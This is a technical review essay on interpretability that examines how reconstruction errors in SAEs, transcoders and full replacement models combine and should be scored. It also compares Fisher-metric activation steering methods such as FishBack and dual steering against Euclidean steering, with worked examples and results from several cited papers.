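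But sharpening is still an error if the aim is to describe the original model, because the model's uncertainty is part of its behaviour. If text followed the model's own probabilities, the average loss would rise by the KL, so a lower average loss means the reconstruction has corrected a mistake in those probabilities. Suppose the model gives "six" a probability of 0.60 and "noon" 0.40, and a reconstruction changes these to 0.80 and 0.20. The average loss falls only if "six" comes next more than about 71% of the time, rather than the 60% the model predicted.

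The effect was large in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the loss fell by 1.15, more than tripling the typical probability of the right token. A model that predicts text that much better is doing something different from the original, even if the SAE's features reveal something about the original.

ScopeSAE's features may still be valuable. The paper reports 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for the TopK SAE, and a language model rated a sample of them as slightly clearer. These features don't depend on the sharpening. In another control, the researchers froze the encoder, so every feature stayed active on the same tokens, and fine-tuned only the decoder, with a KL term added to the squared error. KL fell from 495 to 98, slightly below the TopK SAE's, and the change in loss went from −0.20 to +0.07. The paper uses this experiment to show that the improvement in loss disappears, but the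 fine-tuned version is the better dictionary for explaining the original model.

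## How should the errors of transcoders and whole replacement models be judged?

A replacement model has an error at every layer it replaces, and those errors interact. Transcoders that each score well can still make poor predictions together. Good predictions from the whole model may also depend on errors at some layers offsetting errors at others. Researchers therefore need to score the layers separately, score the whole model, and check whether the replacement responds to changes the same way as the original.

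### How errors combine across layers

Suppose the transcoder at layer ℓ, inserted on its own, shifts the logits by Δz_ℓ. If the errors are small, the shifts from several transcoders add up, and the total KL is about half the variance of their sum:

KL ≈ ½ Var( Σ_ℓ Δz_ℓ ) = Σ_ℓ ½ Var(Δz_ℓ) + Σ_{ℓ<m} Cov(Δz_ℓ, Δz_m)

The first sum on the right adds the Fisher costs of the separate layers. Each covariance depends on a pair of layers, so no score for a single layer includes it.

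In an example with two replaced layers, the original model again assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "noon", 0.40 to "six" and 0.20 to "dawn". The table lists the logit shifts for these words in the same order.

| | Layer 1's shift | Layer 2's shift | Sum of separate Fisher costs | Fisher cost together | Exact KL together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reinforce | (+0.5, 0, −0.5) | (+0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.245 |
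| Errors cancel | (+0.5, 0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0, +0.5) | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Each error on its own has a Fisher cost of 0.07 in both cases. The squared errors could also be identical, since reversing an error doesn't change its length.

In a deep model, even weak correlations matter. If L layers each have a Fisher cost of c, and the average correlation between their logit shifts is ρ, the total is

cL( 1 + (L − 1)ρ )

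With 32 layers and no correlation, the total is 32c. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 131c.

An error also changes the input that later transcoders receive. Let M be a later MLP, T its transcoder, x the MLP's original input and δ the change in that input caused by earlier errors. To first order, the transcoder's error becomes

T(x + δ) − M(x + δ) ≈ ( T(x) − M(x) ) + (J_T − J_M)δ

where J_T and J_M are the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. The usual transcoder scores measure only T(x) − M(x). They leave out whether the transcoder responds to a changed input as the MLP would.

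Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is always 2 in the training text, and an MLP subtracts half of it, leaving 1. A transcoder that always outputs −1 has no error on this text. If an earlier transcoder's error raises the coordinate to 2.4, the MLP would subtract 1.2 and leave 1.2, but the transcoder still subtracts 1 and leaves 1.4. The correct value is 1, so the transcoder doubles the error that reaches the next layer, from 0.2 to 0.4, even though it has no error on the training text.

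### How replacement models score in practice

The best-known replacement models are Anthropic's, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They use cross-layer transcoders, trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer model to minimise squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the small model has 10 million features, an average normalised error of 11.5% and 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and 235 active features per token.

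When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced the small model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately made hard by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The score also depends only on the top token, so it doesn't distinguish a small change that flipped a near tie from a large change in the prediction.

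To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the errors. They add the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. The resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoders are good, because even transcoders that always returned zero would produce it, with the constants supplying every MLP output.

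A better test is how much the model's output depends on the error terms, which are held constant. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features, prompt tokens, errors and possible outputs, and the edges are the direct effects of one node on another. An error node affects other nodes but has no inputs, so its causes can't be traced in the graph. They compute two scores from the graph. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from errors. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

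For one example prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder at each layer, completeness was similar (0.78), but the replacement score was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of this gap. In graphs for another prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step loses about a fifth of its input to errors, the share left at the end is roughly 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the shorter path and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the longer one.

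The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths may be partly artificial. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model repeats the step at each layer, the graph misrepresents the model's structure.

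Both graph scores use the absolute sizes of the edges, so two errors that cancel count as much as two that reinforce each other. The scores therefore measure how much is unexplained, not how much harm the errors do. The unexplained part can also be the most important. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

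Errors also accumulate in image models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each image and text MLP in the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. Individually, the transcoders had normalised errors of 0.04 to 0.30 for the image MLPs and 0.001 to 0.011 for the text MLPs. Most of the text activations came from padding after the end of the prompt, which may partly explain the low text errors.

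Mazur and colleagues then inserted all 32 transcoders without corrections and generated pictures for 512 prompts. They compared the final latents, the compressed form of a picture before the model decodes it. The average cosine similarity with the original latents was 0.784 and the mean squared error was 0.479. The pictures usually kept their layout and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The ordinary KL score can't be used here because an image model has no next-token distribution. The latent error is still a squared error, measured at the end of the computation, so it weights a missing object or a changed texture by how much each changes the latents.

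A check on their error-corrected version indicates roughly how strongly the model can amplify small errors. The corrections should make the replacement exact, apart from rounding. Using the corrected replacement for only the last of the four steps gave a latent error of 0.00008, but using it for only the first gave 0.025, about 300 times as much. Mazur and colleagues attribute the difference to the later steps, which can amplify rounding errors from earlier ones.

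In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced attention as well as MLPs in BT4, a 15-layer model from the Leela Chess Zero project. They judged the faithfulness of each replacement by two Euclidean scores. The relative error ‖δ‖/‖x‖ was below 0.3 for every replacement, and the variance explained was above 0.6. These scores don't determine how the errors of all 30 replacements would combine.

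The study's main claims depend less on the full replacement than this might suggest, because Lin and colleagues tested features by adding or removing their directions in the original model. In one position, the queen could give checkmate by capturing a pawn, and BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.75%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When they copied its activation onto the pawn's square, the probability fell to 9.32%, as expected if the model now treated the pawn as defended. This is good evidence about what the feature does, but it doesn't show that the traced pathway includes everything the model used.

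### The right output from a different computation

A local replacement model matches the original's output by design, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two models respond to changes in the same way. For pairs of features, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one, as predicted by the graph, with the measured change in the later feature when they removed the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72.

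A broader test made the same change to the activations of both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all of the error came from differences in direction. The disagreement grew with each further layer, and the size of the effect could become badly wrong.

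Larger dictionaries did worse on this test, especially on the size of the effects, even though they had lower reconstruction errors. A researcher choosing by squared error would have picked the one whose responses were less like the original's. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. They also say that their checks on individual circuits are coarse, because they usually changed several features at once, looked mainly at whether the effect went in the expected direction, and used the layer where the effect was largest.

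*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a test that doesn't rely on frozen parts. The test replaces all four MLPs of a 67-million-parameter language model and compares transcoders with the paper's own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called components, and predicts which ones the model needs for each token. Training removes random or deliberately damaging combinations of the other components and penalizes any resulting KL. The decomposed model keeps the original architecture, so running it with fewer components runs part of the original computation.

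Transcoders trained on squared error raised the model's loss more than VPD did at the same sparsity, whichever of three ways Bushnaq and colleagues counted active parts. But VPD trains on output divergence and these transcoders don't, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. They therefore trained transcoders on KL too, and evaluated every replacement in three ways:

- One layer at a time: a single MLP is replaced and the rest of the model stays as it was.
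- Clean inputs: all four MLPs are replaced, but each transcoder reads the activation that the original model would have had.
- Propagated errors: all four MLPs are replaced, and each transcoder reads the activation that the altered model has actually produced.

A perfect copy of each MLP would score the same in all three. The table shows how far the loss rises above the original 2.71. For transcoders trained with all four layers replaced, the matching score is the best reported.

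| Replacement and how it was trained | Same test as in training | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 with propagated errors |
| Transcoders, propagated errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A rise of 2.9 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell to about an eighteenth of its original value. The transcoders trained on clean inputs had the lowest loss of any full replacement when tested on clean inputs, and the highest when they took each other's output as input. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem.

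Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with propagated errors learn to compensate for the systematic errors of earlier transcoders as well as imitate their own MLPs. Training on clean inputs could also encourage cancellation, since KL measured on the whole model is zero for the cancelling pair in the two-layer example, just as it is for two perfect transcoders. Plain end-to-end SAEs had the same weakness, with good predictions alongside large errors in later layers, but a full replacement has many more places where one error can cancel another.

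KL-trained transcoders were also less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points and matched each feature with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on squared error, but only 0.44 for those trained on KL. VPD also scored low, at about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

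If the errors at four layers were uncorrelated, the variance formula implies that replacing all four should raise the loss by about the sum of the four single-layer rises. For transcoders trained one layer at a time, four times the single-layer figure in the table is 0.52 to 0.76, and the measured rise was 0.56 to 0.99, so their errors seem to reinforce each other only slightly. For VPD, the four single-layer rises would add up to at least 1.28, but replacing all four MLPs raised the loss by no more than 0.42.

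An imperfect replacement with independent errors should therefore do less damage when it replaces only one layer, so VPD's equal scores are not quite what we should expect. Some of VPD's errors may cancel, the untouched MLPs may work poorly with a layer that has lost many of its components, or the formula may be inaccurate for errors this large. VPD's stability is good evidence that it isn't fitted to one test, but the evidence comes from the method's developers and covers only one small model. The three-way test also left out transcoders trained on squared error, which most published replacement models use.

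### Does output sensitivity reveal which parts work together?

A good decomposition should also group parts that belong to the same mechanism. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner, working at Goodfire, tested whether the Fisher metric can find these groups, since parts with similar effects on the output could be doing the same job. Before running the main experiment, Mayner recorded the prediction that Fisher would perform better.

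The experiment used 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. Mayner grouped the components in ten ways and compared each grouping with the true one by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Grouping by coactivation, which puts components together if they matter on the same inputs, scored 0.992. Grouping by Fisher similarity scored −0.012. A Kronecker-factored measure that also uses information about the components' parameters scored 0.248.

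To see why this can happen, consider how the metric compares two changes a and b to an activation:

similarity = aᵀGb / √( aᵀGa × bᵀGb )

The similarity between two components is the correlation between their logit shifts, which also determines whether two errors reinforce each other. It depends on how the components change the output, not on when they are active. For example, a component that recognises clock times and one that recognises dice could both raise the probability of "six". Their similarity would be 1 even if they were never active in the same text.

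Parts of a single mechanism can also have unrelated effects. In the three-word example, suppose one component shifts the logits by (+0.5, 0, −0.5) and another by (0, +0.6, −0.2). These shifts have zero correlation, but the components might always be active together and both be needed for the right answer.

Mayner tested this weakness in artificial cases where independent components had the same effect on the output. Coactivation scored 0.484 higher than Fisher when the components' triggers were uncorrelated. Fisher did better on a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions, scoring 0.361 against −0.001 for coactivation. But coactivation carried almost no information about the true groups there, so the result doesn't show that Fisher beats a working alternative.

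Coactivation also did better on Goodfire's 67-million-parameter language model, which has no known grouping to compare with. When Mayner kept only some of the groups, coactivation gave the lowest KL. Fisher did worse than even a control that ignored the direction of each component's effect. A test of possessive pronouns used the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" and the target "her". Activating only the groups chosen by coactivation restored 99.9% of the target's lost log-probability, while groups from two other gradient-based measures restored almost none.

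Mayner's coactivation measure also uses information about the output, so this result doesn't show that activations are more useful than outputs. The measure compares when components are causally important, which the decomposition learns by removing components and checking whether the output changes. The useful information was when each part affects the output, which Fisher similarity leaves out. The result also doesn't count against using G to weight reconstruction errors, because the aim there is to measure how much damage an error does, not which other parts it belongs with.

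### Scores that would expose the wrong computation

No single score distinguishes a faithful replacement from one with compensating errors, but a few comparisons can.

| Comparison | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| KL of the whole replacement, without corrections, against the sum of the single-layer KLs | The whole is far below the sum | Errors at different layers cancel |
| KL with clean inputs against KL with propagated errors | A large gap in either direction | Transcoders depend on the inputs they were trained with |
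| Activations at later layers against the original ones | Large errors despite a low KL | The replacement reaches the output by another route |
| Response to the same change in both models | Different responses | Parts of the computation are missing or wrong |

The whole-model KL still has to be low, or the replacement isn't producing the right output. The last comparison matters most for Ameisen and colleagues' corrected models, because the corrections make the KL zero on the prompt being studied.

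A researcher can make that last comparison sensitive to the output. If r is the change in the original model's logits after an edit, and r′ is the change in the replacement's, then ½ Var(r′ − r) estimates how much the difference between the two changes affects the prediction. For larger edits, the researcher can directly measure the KL divergence between the two edited models' predictions.

For example, the small model that Ameisen and colleagues studied completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Suppose a replacement has learned to predict "basketball" from the words "plays the sport of" alone. Its KL on this prompt could be zero in all three of Bushnaq and colleagues' tests. Changing the name to a tennis player's would expose the problem, because the original model's prediction should change and the replacement's would not.

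A researcher has to think of the right edit, though. VPD's adversarial test automates part of the search by looking for the most damaging way to remove components that the method classifies as unnecessary. The KL from the original model was 0.83 with 20 steps of search, 3.84 with 80 and 25.3 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition doesn't withstand the longer searches, but don't think a faithful decomposition would necessarily have to withstand every attack. How hard a search it should survive is still an open question.

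## Do output-sensitive metrics predict and reduce the side effects of steering?

Researchers can use the Fisher metric G to choose a change to an activation as well as to score one. For small changes, G predicts how much a steering method will disturb a model's next prediction, and steps chosen with G usually disturb it less than ordinary steps with the same intended effect. The reported reductions range from a factor of 1.3 to more than 100, largely because the studies measured different things. There is much less evidence about side effects on fluency, long responses and unrelated skills.

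### Comparing steering methods fairly

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. The researcher adds a vector to the activation at some layer:

h → h + sv

Here v is a direction associated with a concept and s is the strength. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method, v is the average activation on texts that show the behaviour minus the average on texts that don't.

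Side effects usually grow with steering strength, so a method can seem to have few side effects only because it steers weakly. A fair test adjusts each method's strength until all of them produce the same intended change, then compares their off-target divergence, the change in predictions unrelated to the target.

Suppose a model gives "run" a probability of 0.05, "runs" 0.05, "to" 0.45 and "the" 0.45, and a researcher wants to make "runs" more likely than "run". Moving the activation one unit along its second coordinate raises the logit of "runs" by 0.5 and lowers that of "run" by 0.5. Moving it one unit along the first coordinate does the same, but also raises the logit of "to" by 1 and lowers that of "the" by 1. Both steps take "runs" from 50% to 73% of the combined probability of "run" and "runs", but only the step along the second coordinate leaves the balance between "to" and "the"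 unchanged.

### The cheapest direction

Let q be the gradient of the target quantity with respect to the activation, so that a small change δ moves the target by qᵀδ. To move it by ρ with the least predicted divergence, we have to

minimise ½δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ

At the minimum, no small adjustment that keeps qᵀδ fixed can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, Gδ, must therefore be parallel to q, so Gδ = νq for some number ν. Solving this for δ and choosing ν to satisfy the constraint gives

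δ = ρG⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

Fisher cost = ρ² / (2qᵀG⁺q)

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts G along the directions with non-zero eigenvalues and sends the others to zero.

If G is the identity, the formula becomes δ = ρq/(qᵀq), a step straight along the gradient. This is Euclidean steering, and it is the shortest step that produces the intended change. The Fisher step is usually longer, because it moves further in directions that hardly affect other predictions. Its extra length is a risk, since the quadratic approximation gets worse for long changes. According to that approximation, the Euclidean step costs more by a factor of

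(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁺q) / (qᵀq)²

This factor is 1 when q lies along a single eigenvector of G. A gain therefore requires both an uneven metric and a target gradient that combines directions of different sensitivity.

In the example, q = (1, 1), and G has entries G₁₁ = 0.925 and G₁₂ = G₂₁ = G₂₂ = 0.025. The table shows the steps for ρ = 1, including two with damping, which replaces G with G + αI.

| Metric | Step δ | Length | Fisher cost |
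|---|---|---|---|
| G | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.0125 |
| G + 0.1I | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.91 | 0.016 |
| G + I | (0.34, 0.66) | 0.74 | 0.066 |
| Identity (Euclidean) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.125 |

The Fisher step has a tenth of the Euclidean step's cost and doesn't affect "to" and "the" at all.

Damping isn't needed here, but it usually is in real models. If a direction has a very small eigenvalue, the undamped formula may give a step along it that goes far beyond the range where G is accurate. If the eigenvalue is zero and q has a component along that direction, the approximation implies that the target can change without changing the model's outputs, and the formula no longer applies. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns probability only to words like "father" and "uncle". Its output Fisher matrix then contains almost no information about moving probability from "father" to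 "mother". Damping gives a usable step but moves the solution back towards the Euclidean one.

### Steering at the final layer

Park and colleagues began this line of work at the final layer, where there is no Jacobian and G is simply H. They start with a linear probe β, which scores a concept by the dot product β·h_L. Ordinary steering adds β to the activation, but β is a rule for measuring activations, and nothing guarantees that it is also a good direction to move in. Their method, dual steering, adds β to the average unembedding row w̄ instead. Each small step Δ solves

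HΔ = εβ

where ε is a small number, and the method then recomputes H. This is the cheapest-direction formula applied repeatedly. Park and colleagues prove that the activation with the lowest exact KL for a given probe score, if one exists, lies on this path, so the result isn't limited to small changes. Their practical version adds damping and follows the path only approximately.

Minimizing total KL also minimizes off-target divergence if the concept is separable from everything else. For the prompt "He is my", separability would mean that, in the model's predictions, the gender of the next word is independent of whether it refers to a parent, a sibling or a friend. Changing the gender should then move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Real predictions follow this pattern only roughly. The proof also assumes a perfect probe, while real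 probes are trained on limited data.

In tests on Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2, dual steering preserved off-target predictions better than Euclidean steering. On a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", Euclidean steering towards third-person verbs also shifted a lot of probability to the word "to". Dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When the task was to steer from a cat to a dog, Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of both animals the top result.

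Euclidean steering sometimes worked well too, particularly when almost all the probability was already on the relevant word pairs and the steering direction shifted probability within those pairs. Even then, it could change the ranking of unrelated tokens.

### Carrying the method to earlier layers

People usually steer at intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues left to future work. Wang and colleagues extended the method to these layers with FishBack, using the full G for GPT-2 Small and an approximation for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered verbs towards the third person ("runs"), the progressive ("running") and the past tense ("ran"). For each prompt, they set the new form's share of the verbs' probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and compared off-target divergence at exactly that share.

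The table gives each method's off-target divergence divided by FishBack's. Each entry shows the median, the range of the middle half of cases in brackets, and the percentage of cases that FishBack won. The figures cover all four GPT-2 layers tested but only the early and middle layers of the larger models.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), 69% | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), 69% | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), 71% |
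| ActAdd (one pair of prompts) | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), 94% | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), 85% | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), 85% |
| ITI (probe directions) | 2.01 (1.11–5.59), 80% | 3.08 (1.05–7.91), 78% | 3.61 (1.37–9.44), 88% |
| ReFT (learned change) | 2.67 (1.36–8.52), 87% | 2.20 (0.89–5.60), 71% | 1.93 (0.94–5.87), 70% |
| Representation Surgery (fitted affine map) | 1.97 (1.16–4.99), 81% | 2.75 (1.06–7.07), 77% | 2.11 (1.00–5.72), 75% |
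| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), 64% | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), 64% | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), 67% |
| FishBack with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), 80% | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), 70% | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), 87% |

FishBack had fewer side effects than every other method in most cases, but not reliably enough to predict the result for any one prompt. CAA had fewer in about three cases out of ten. The second-to-last row compares FishBack with the best competitor for each case, chosen with hindsight, and FishBack still had fewer side effects about two thirds of the time.

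The last row is the best evidence about the metric itself, because it removes only the correction that G provides. Its gains of 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 are smaller than many of those above, so part of FishBack's advantage over other methods comes from other steps, such as recomputing the direction for each prompt. The Qwen figure also comes from a selected group, because a comparison counts only if both methods reach the target. At these layers, the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of targets, while FishBack reached 68% to 75%.

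The advantage over Euclidean steering was no longer statistically significant about three quarters of the way through both larger models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the metric being less uneven there, which leaves less to correct. The advantage persisted at every layer of GPT-2 Small, where the metric stayed very uneven.

They also tested whether the Jacobian is necessary by applying H directly at the earlier layers. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, this caused a median of 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target divergence as using G, depending on the layer. The Llama results were similar at most layers but came from very few cases. In the 8B models, the direction obtained from H was nearly parallel to the Euclidean one, so applying the final layer's metric at earlier layers was little different from Euclidean steering.

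FishBack's measure of off-target divergence misses any change that multiplies the probability of every off-target word by the same factor. It removes all the verb forms, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and computes KL. Suppose steering reduces the verbs' combined probability from 0.80 to 0.40 and triples the probability of every other word. The measure is zero because the relative probabilities of the other words haven't changed. Park and colleagues' version includes the verbs' total and would give at least 0.33. Wang and colleagues argue that their measure captures the dominant part of the off-target change when verb forms have little probability, and say that this holds for their prompts. But verb forms held at least 0.7 of the probability in all of those prompts, so the part they measure has a weight of 0.3 or less in their own breakdown.

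### Predicting the gain beforehand

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, by Dario Picozzi, tests a stronger claim: that G can predict how much a Fisher step will save before anyone takes it. For a step along u, the predicted cost per squared unit of intended change is

Π(u) = uᵀGu / (qᵀu)²

The predicted saving is Π for the Euclidean direction q divided by Π for the damped Fisher direction (G + αI)⁻¹q. Picozzi calculated this saving for 11 models from six families, at three depths and for three steering objectives, then took a step in each direction and measured the resulting KL. Across 3,515 usable measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted saving was 0.967. The predictions had no fitted parameters, and they tracked large savings about as well as small ones.

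The predictions became less accurate as the steps got larger. At the three step sizes tested, the measured reduction in side effects averaged 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted reduction. The reduction averaged about 12-fold when steering a quarter of the way through the models, 11-fold halfway through and 7-fold three quarters of the way through.

For larger changes, Picozzi recomputed both directions after each small step. Over 216 prompts, the Euclidean paths accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL as the Fisher paths, depending on the model, objective and size of the change. These totals add up the KL between each prediction and the next, not between the original prediction and the final one, so the 127-fold figure doesn't mean that the final output was 127 times less disturbed. The totals also depend on the number of steps. Dividing a short straight path into ten equal steps makes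 the KL of each step a hundredth of the KL for the whole path taken in one step, so the total falls to a tenth although the endpoint is the same.

### Why the gains differ so much

FishBack reduced off-target divergence by a median factor of 1.3 to 2.5 relative to Euclidean steering, while Picozzi's method reduced it by an average factor of around 10. Nobody seems to have run both methods on the same prompts, but several differences between the studies probably contribute to the gap.

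One difference is the size of the intended change. Picozzi's longest paths changed the log-odds of the target by 0.4, which would move an even choice to 60%. FishBack moves a verb form's share from 0.3 to 0.9, which changes the log-odds by about 3. In Picozzi's results, the advantage falls short of the prediction as steps get longer, but the decline over the range tested is too small to explain the whole gap.

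The objectives also differ. Picozzi's include preferences between true and false statements about capital cities, as well as sycophancy and writing style in chat models. In FishBack's prompts, verb forms already dominated the prediction. How much steering's side effects can be reduced depends on how the target gradient is spread across the eigenvectors of G, and there is no reason to expect this to be the same for a verb ending and a factual preference. Park and colleagues found that Euclidean steering works best when the relevant word pairs hold nearly all the probability, which suggests that FishBack's prompts may have been relatively easy for Euclidean steering.

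The two papers also measure different divergences. Picozzi's 3,515 measurements use the KL of the full output, including the intended change, whereas FishBack's measure excludes the verb forms. For chat models, Picozzi measured KL on unrelated prompts and found reductions by factors of 8 to 74 for sycophancy, 30 to 190 for facts about capitals and 4 to 550 for style. These figures compare averages over 12 prompts, so a few prompts with very large divergences can dominate them. Such outliers have little effect on FishBack's medians.

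The effect of damping is harder to assess. Picozzi typically sets the damping α to 1% of G's largest eigenvalue, while FishBack uses the median positive eigenvalue, which is far smaller in GPT-2. Picozzi proves that damping shrinks the advantage over Euclidean steering when the damped metric is used to evaluate both methods. This suggests that weaker damping should have helped FishBack, unless it made the steps too long or too noisy for the approximation to hold.

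Finally, FishBack doesn't take the cheapest step. The solved direction sometimes made such slow progress towards the target that Wang and colleagues fixed the mixture in advance:

applied direction = c q̂ + √(1 − c²) û

Here q̂ is the unit vector along the target gradient, and û is the unit vector along the part of the solved direction perpendicular to q̂. The constant c is 0.3 for GPT-2 and 0.5 for the larger models. For each unit along q̂, the step therefore moves 3.2 units along û in GPT-2 and 1.7 in the larger models, regardless of the ratio in the solved direction.

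The paper's median angles imply that the solution required a correction of about 7.6 units at layer 3 of GPT-2, so FishBack applied less than half of it. At the deepest layers tested in Llama and Qwen, the solution required only about 0.7 and 0.6 units, so FishBack applied 2.5 to 3 times the required amount. Overcorrection matters because the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the solution. In the example with "run" and "runs", the correction moves (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Doubling it gives (−0.5, 1.5), which has a penalty of 0.125, the same as with no correction.

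I think this may partly explain why the advantage disappeared at those layers. It can't be the full explanation, because FishBack also applied about twice the solved correction at the middle layers and still beat Euclidean steering there. Damping makes the solved correction smaller than the true optimum, so the real excess is probably smaller than these figures indicate.

### Steering with SAE features

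An SAE gives researchers a ready-made set of steering directions, many with readable descriptions, but results so far have been discouraging. According to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering.

The metric offers one possible explanation. A feature's direction d shows how the SAE writes that feature into its reconstruction, which needn't be the cheapest way to change the related behaviour. Compared with the cheapest step, steering along d costs more by a factor of

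(dᵀGd)(qᵀG⁺q) / (qᵀd)²

The factor equals 1 only if d is parallel to G⁺q, in which case the formula for the least disruptive direction applies. For a given target, qᵀG⁺q is the same for every feature, so a researcher can rank features by dᵀGd/(qᵀd)² and choose the one with the lowest value.

This is the inverse of the ratio that predicted selectivity well in Picozzi's feature removals. That result is encouraging, but the experiment only removed active features from one small model. Adding a feature that isn't already active on the text may push the activation much further from its usual range. There seems to be no published test of whether this ranking picks SAE features with fewer side effects at a matched strength.

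### Fitting the geometry to activations

G describes small steps from one activation, but some steering tasks involve moving a long way, such as from "Monday" to "Thursday". In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) take their geometry from the activations themselves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions. For the days of the week, both curves were loops with the days in order.

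They then compared distances between activations with distances along the output curve.

| Concept | Correlation for distance along the activation curve | Correlation for straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the activation curve moved the prediction through neighbouring answers, such as Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday. Straight-line steering made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day.

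Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering should follow the geometry of natural activations. Their method requires a concept with a known structure and enough examples to fit a curve, while G can be calculated for a single prompt and any differentiable target. Wang and colleagues also object that a fitted curve isn't guaranteed to be optimal. But a curve through real activations is less likely to lead the model into states it never normally enters, a risk that G does not protect against.

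The two approaches also differ on what counts as a side effect. Under the Fisher metric, the shortest path from a prediction that is certainly "Monday" to one that is certainly "Thursday" moves probability directly from one word to the other. Going through "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" is three times as long, because the metric doesn't treat neighbouring days as similar. Wurgaft and colleagues consider this kind of direct jump unnatural. They discuss a pullback geometry and expect it to agree with their fitted one, but their version keeps the outputs close to the curve of natural predictions, while the formula for the smallest steering step under the Fisher metric has no such restriction.

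I expect the Fisher step to work better for a small change of verb form, but there is better evidence for the fitted curve when the move is a long one through an ordered set of answers.

### Fluency, long responses and other skills

FishBack's results concern a single next token, but a steering vector may act on every token of a long response. *Steering Externalities* (2026) finds that the KL between the steered and original models is largest in the first few tokens of a response, which then shape the rest. A low divergence at the first token is therefore useful, but it doesn't rule out side effects later in the response.

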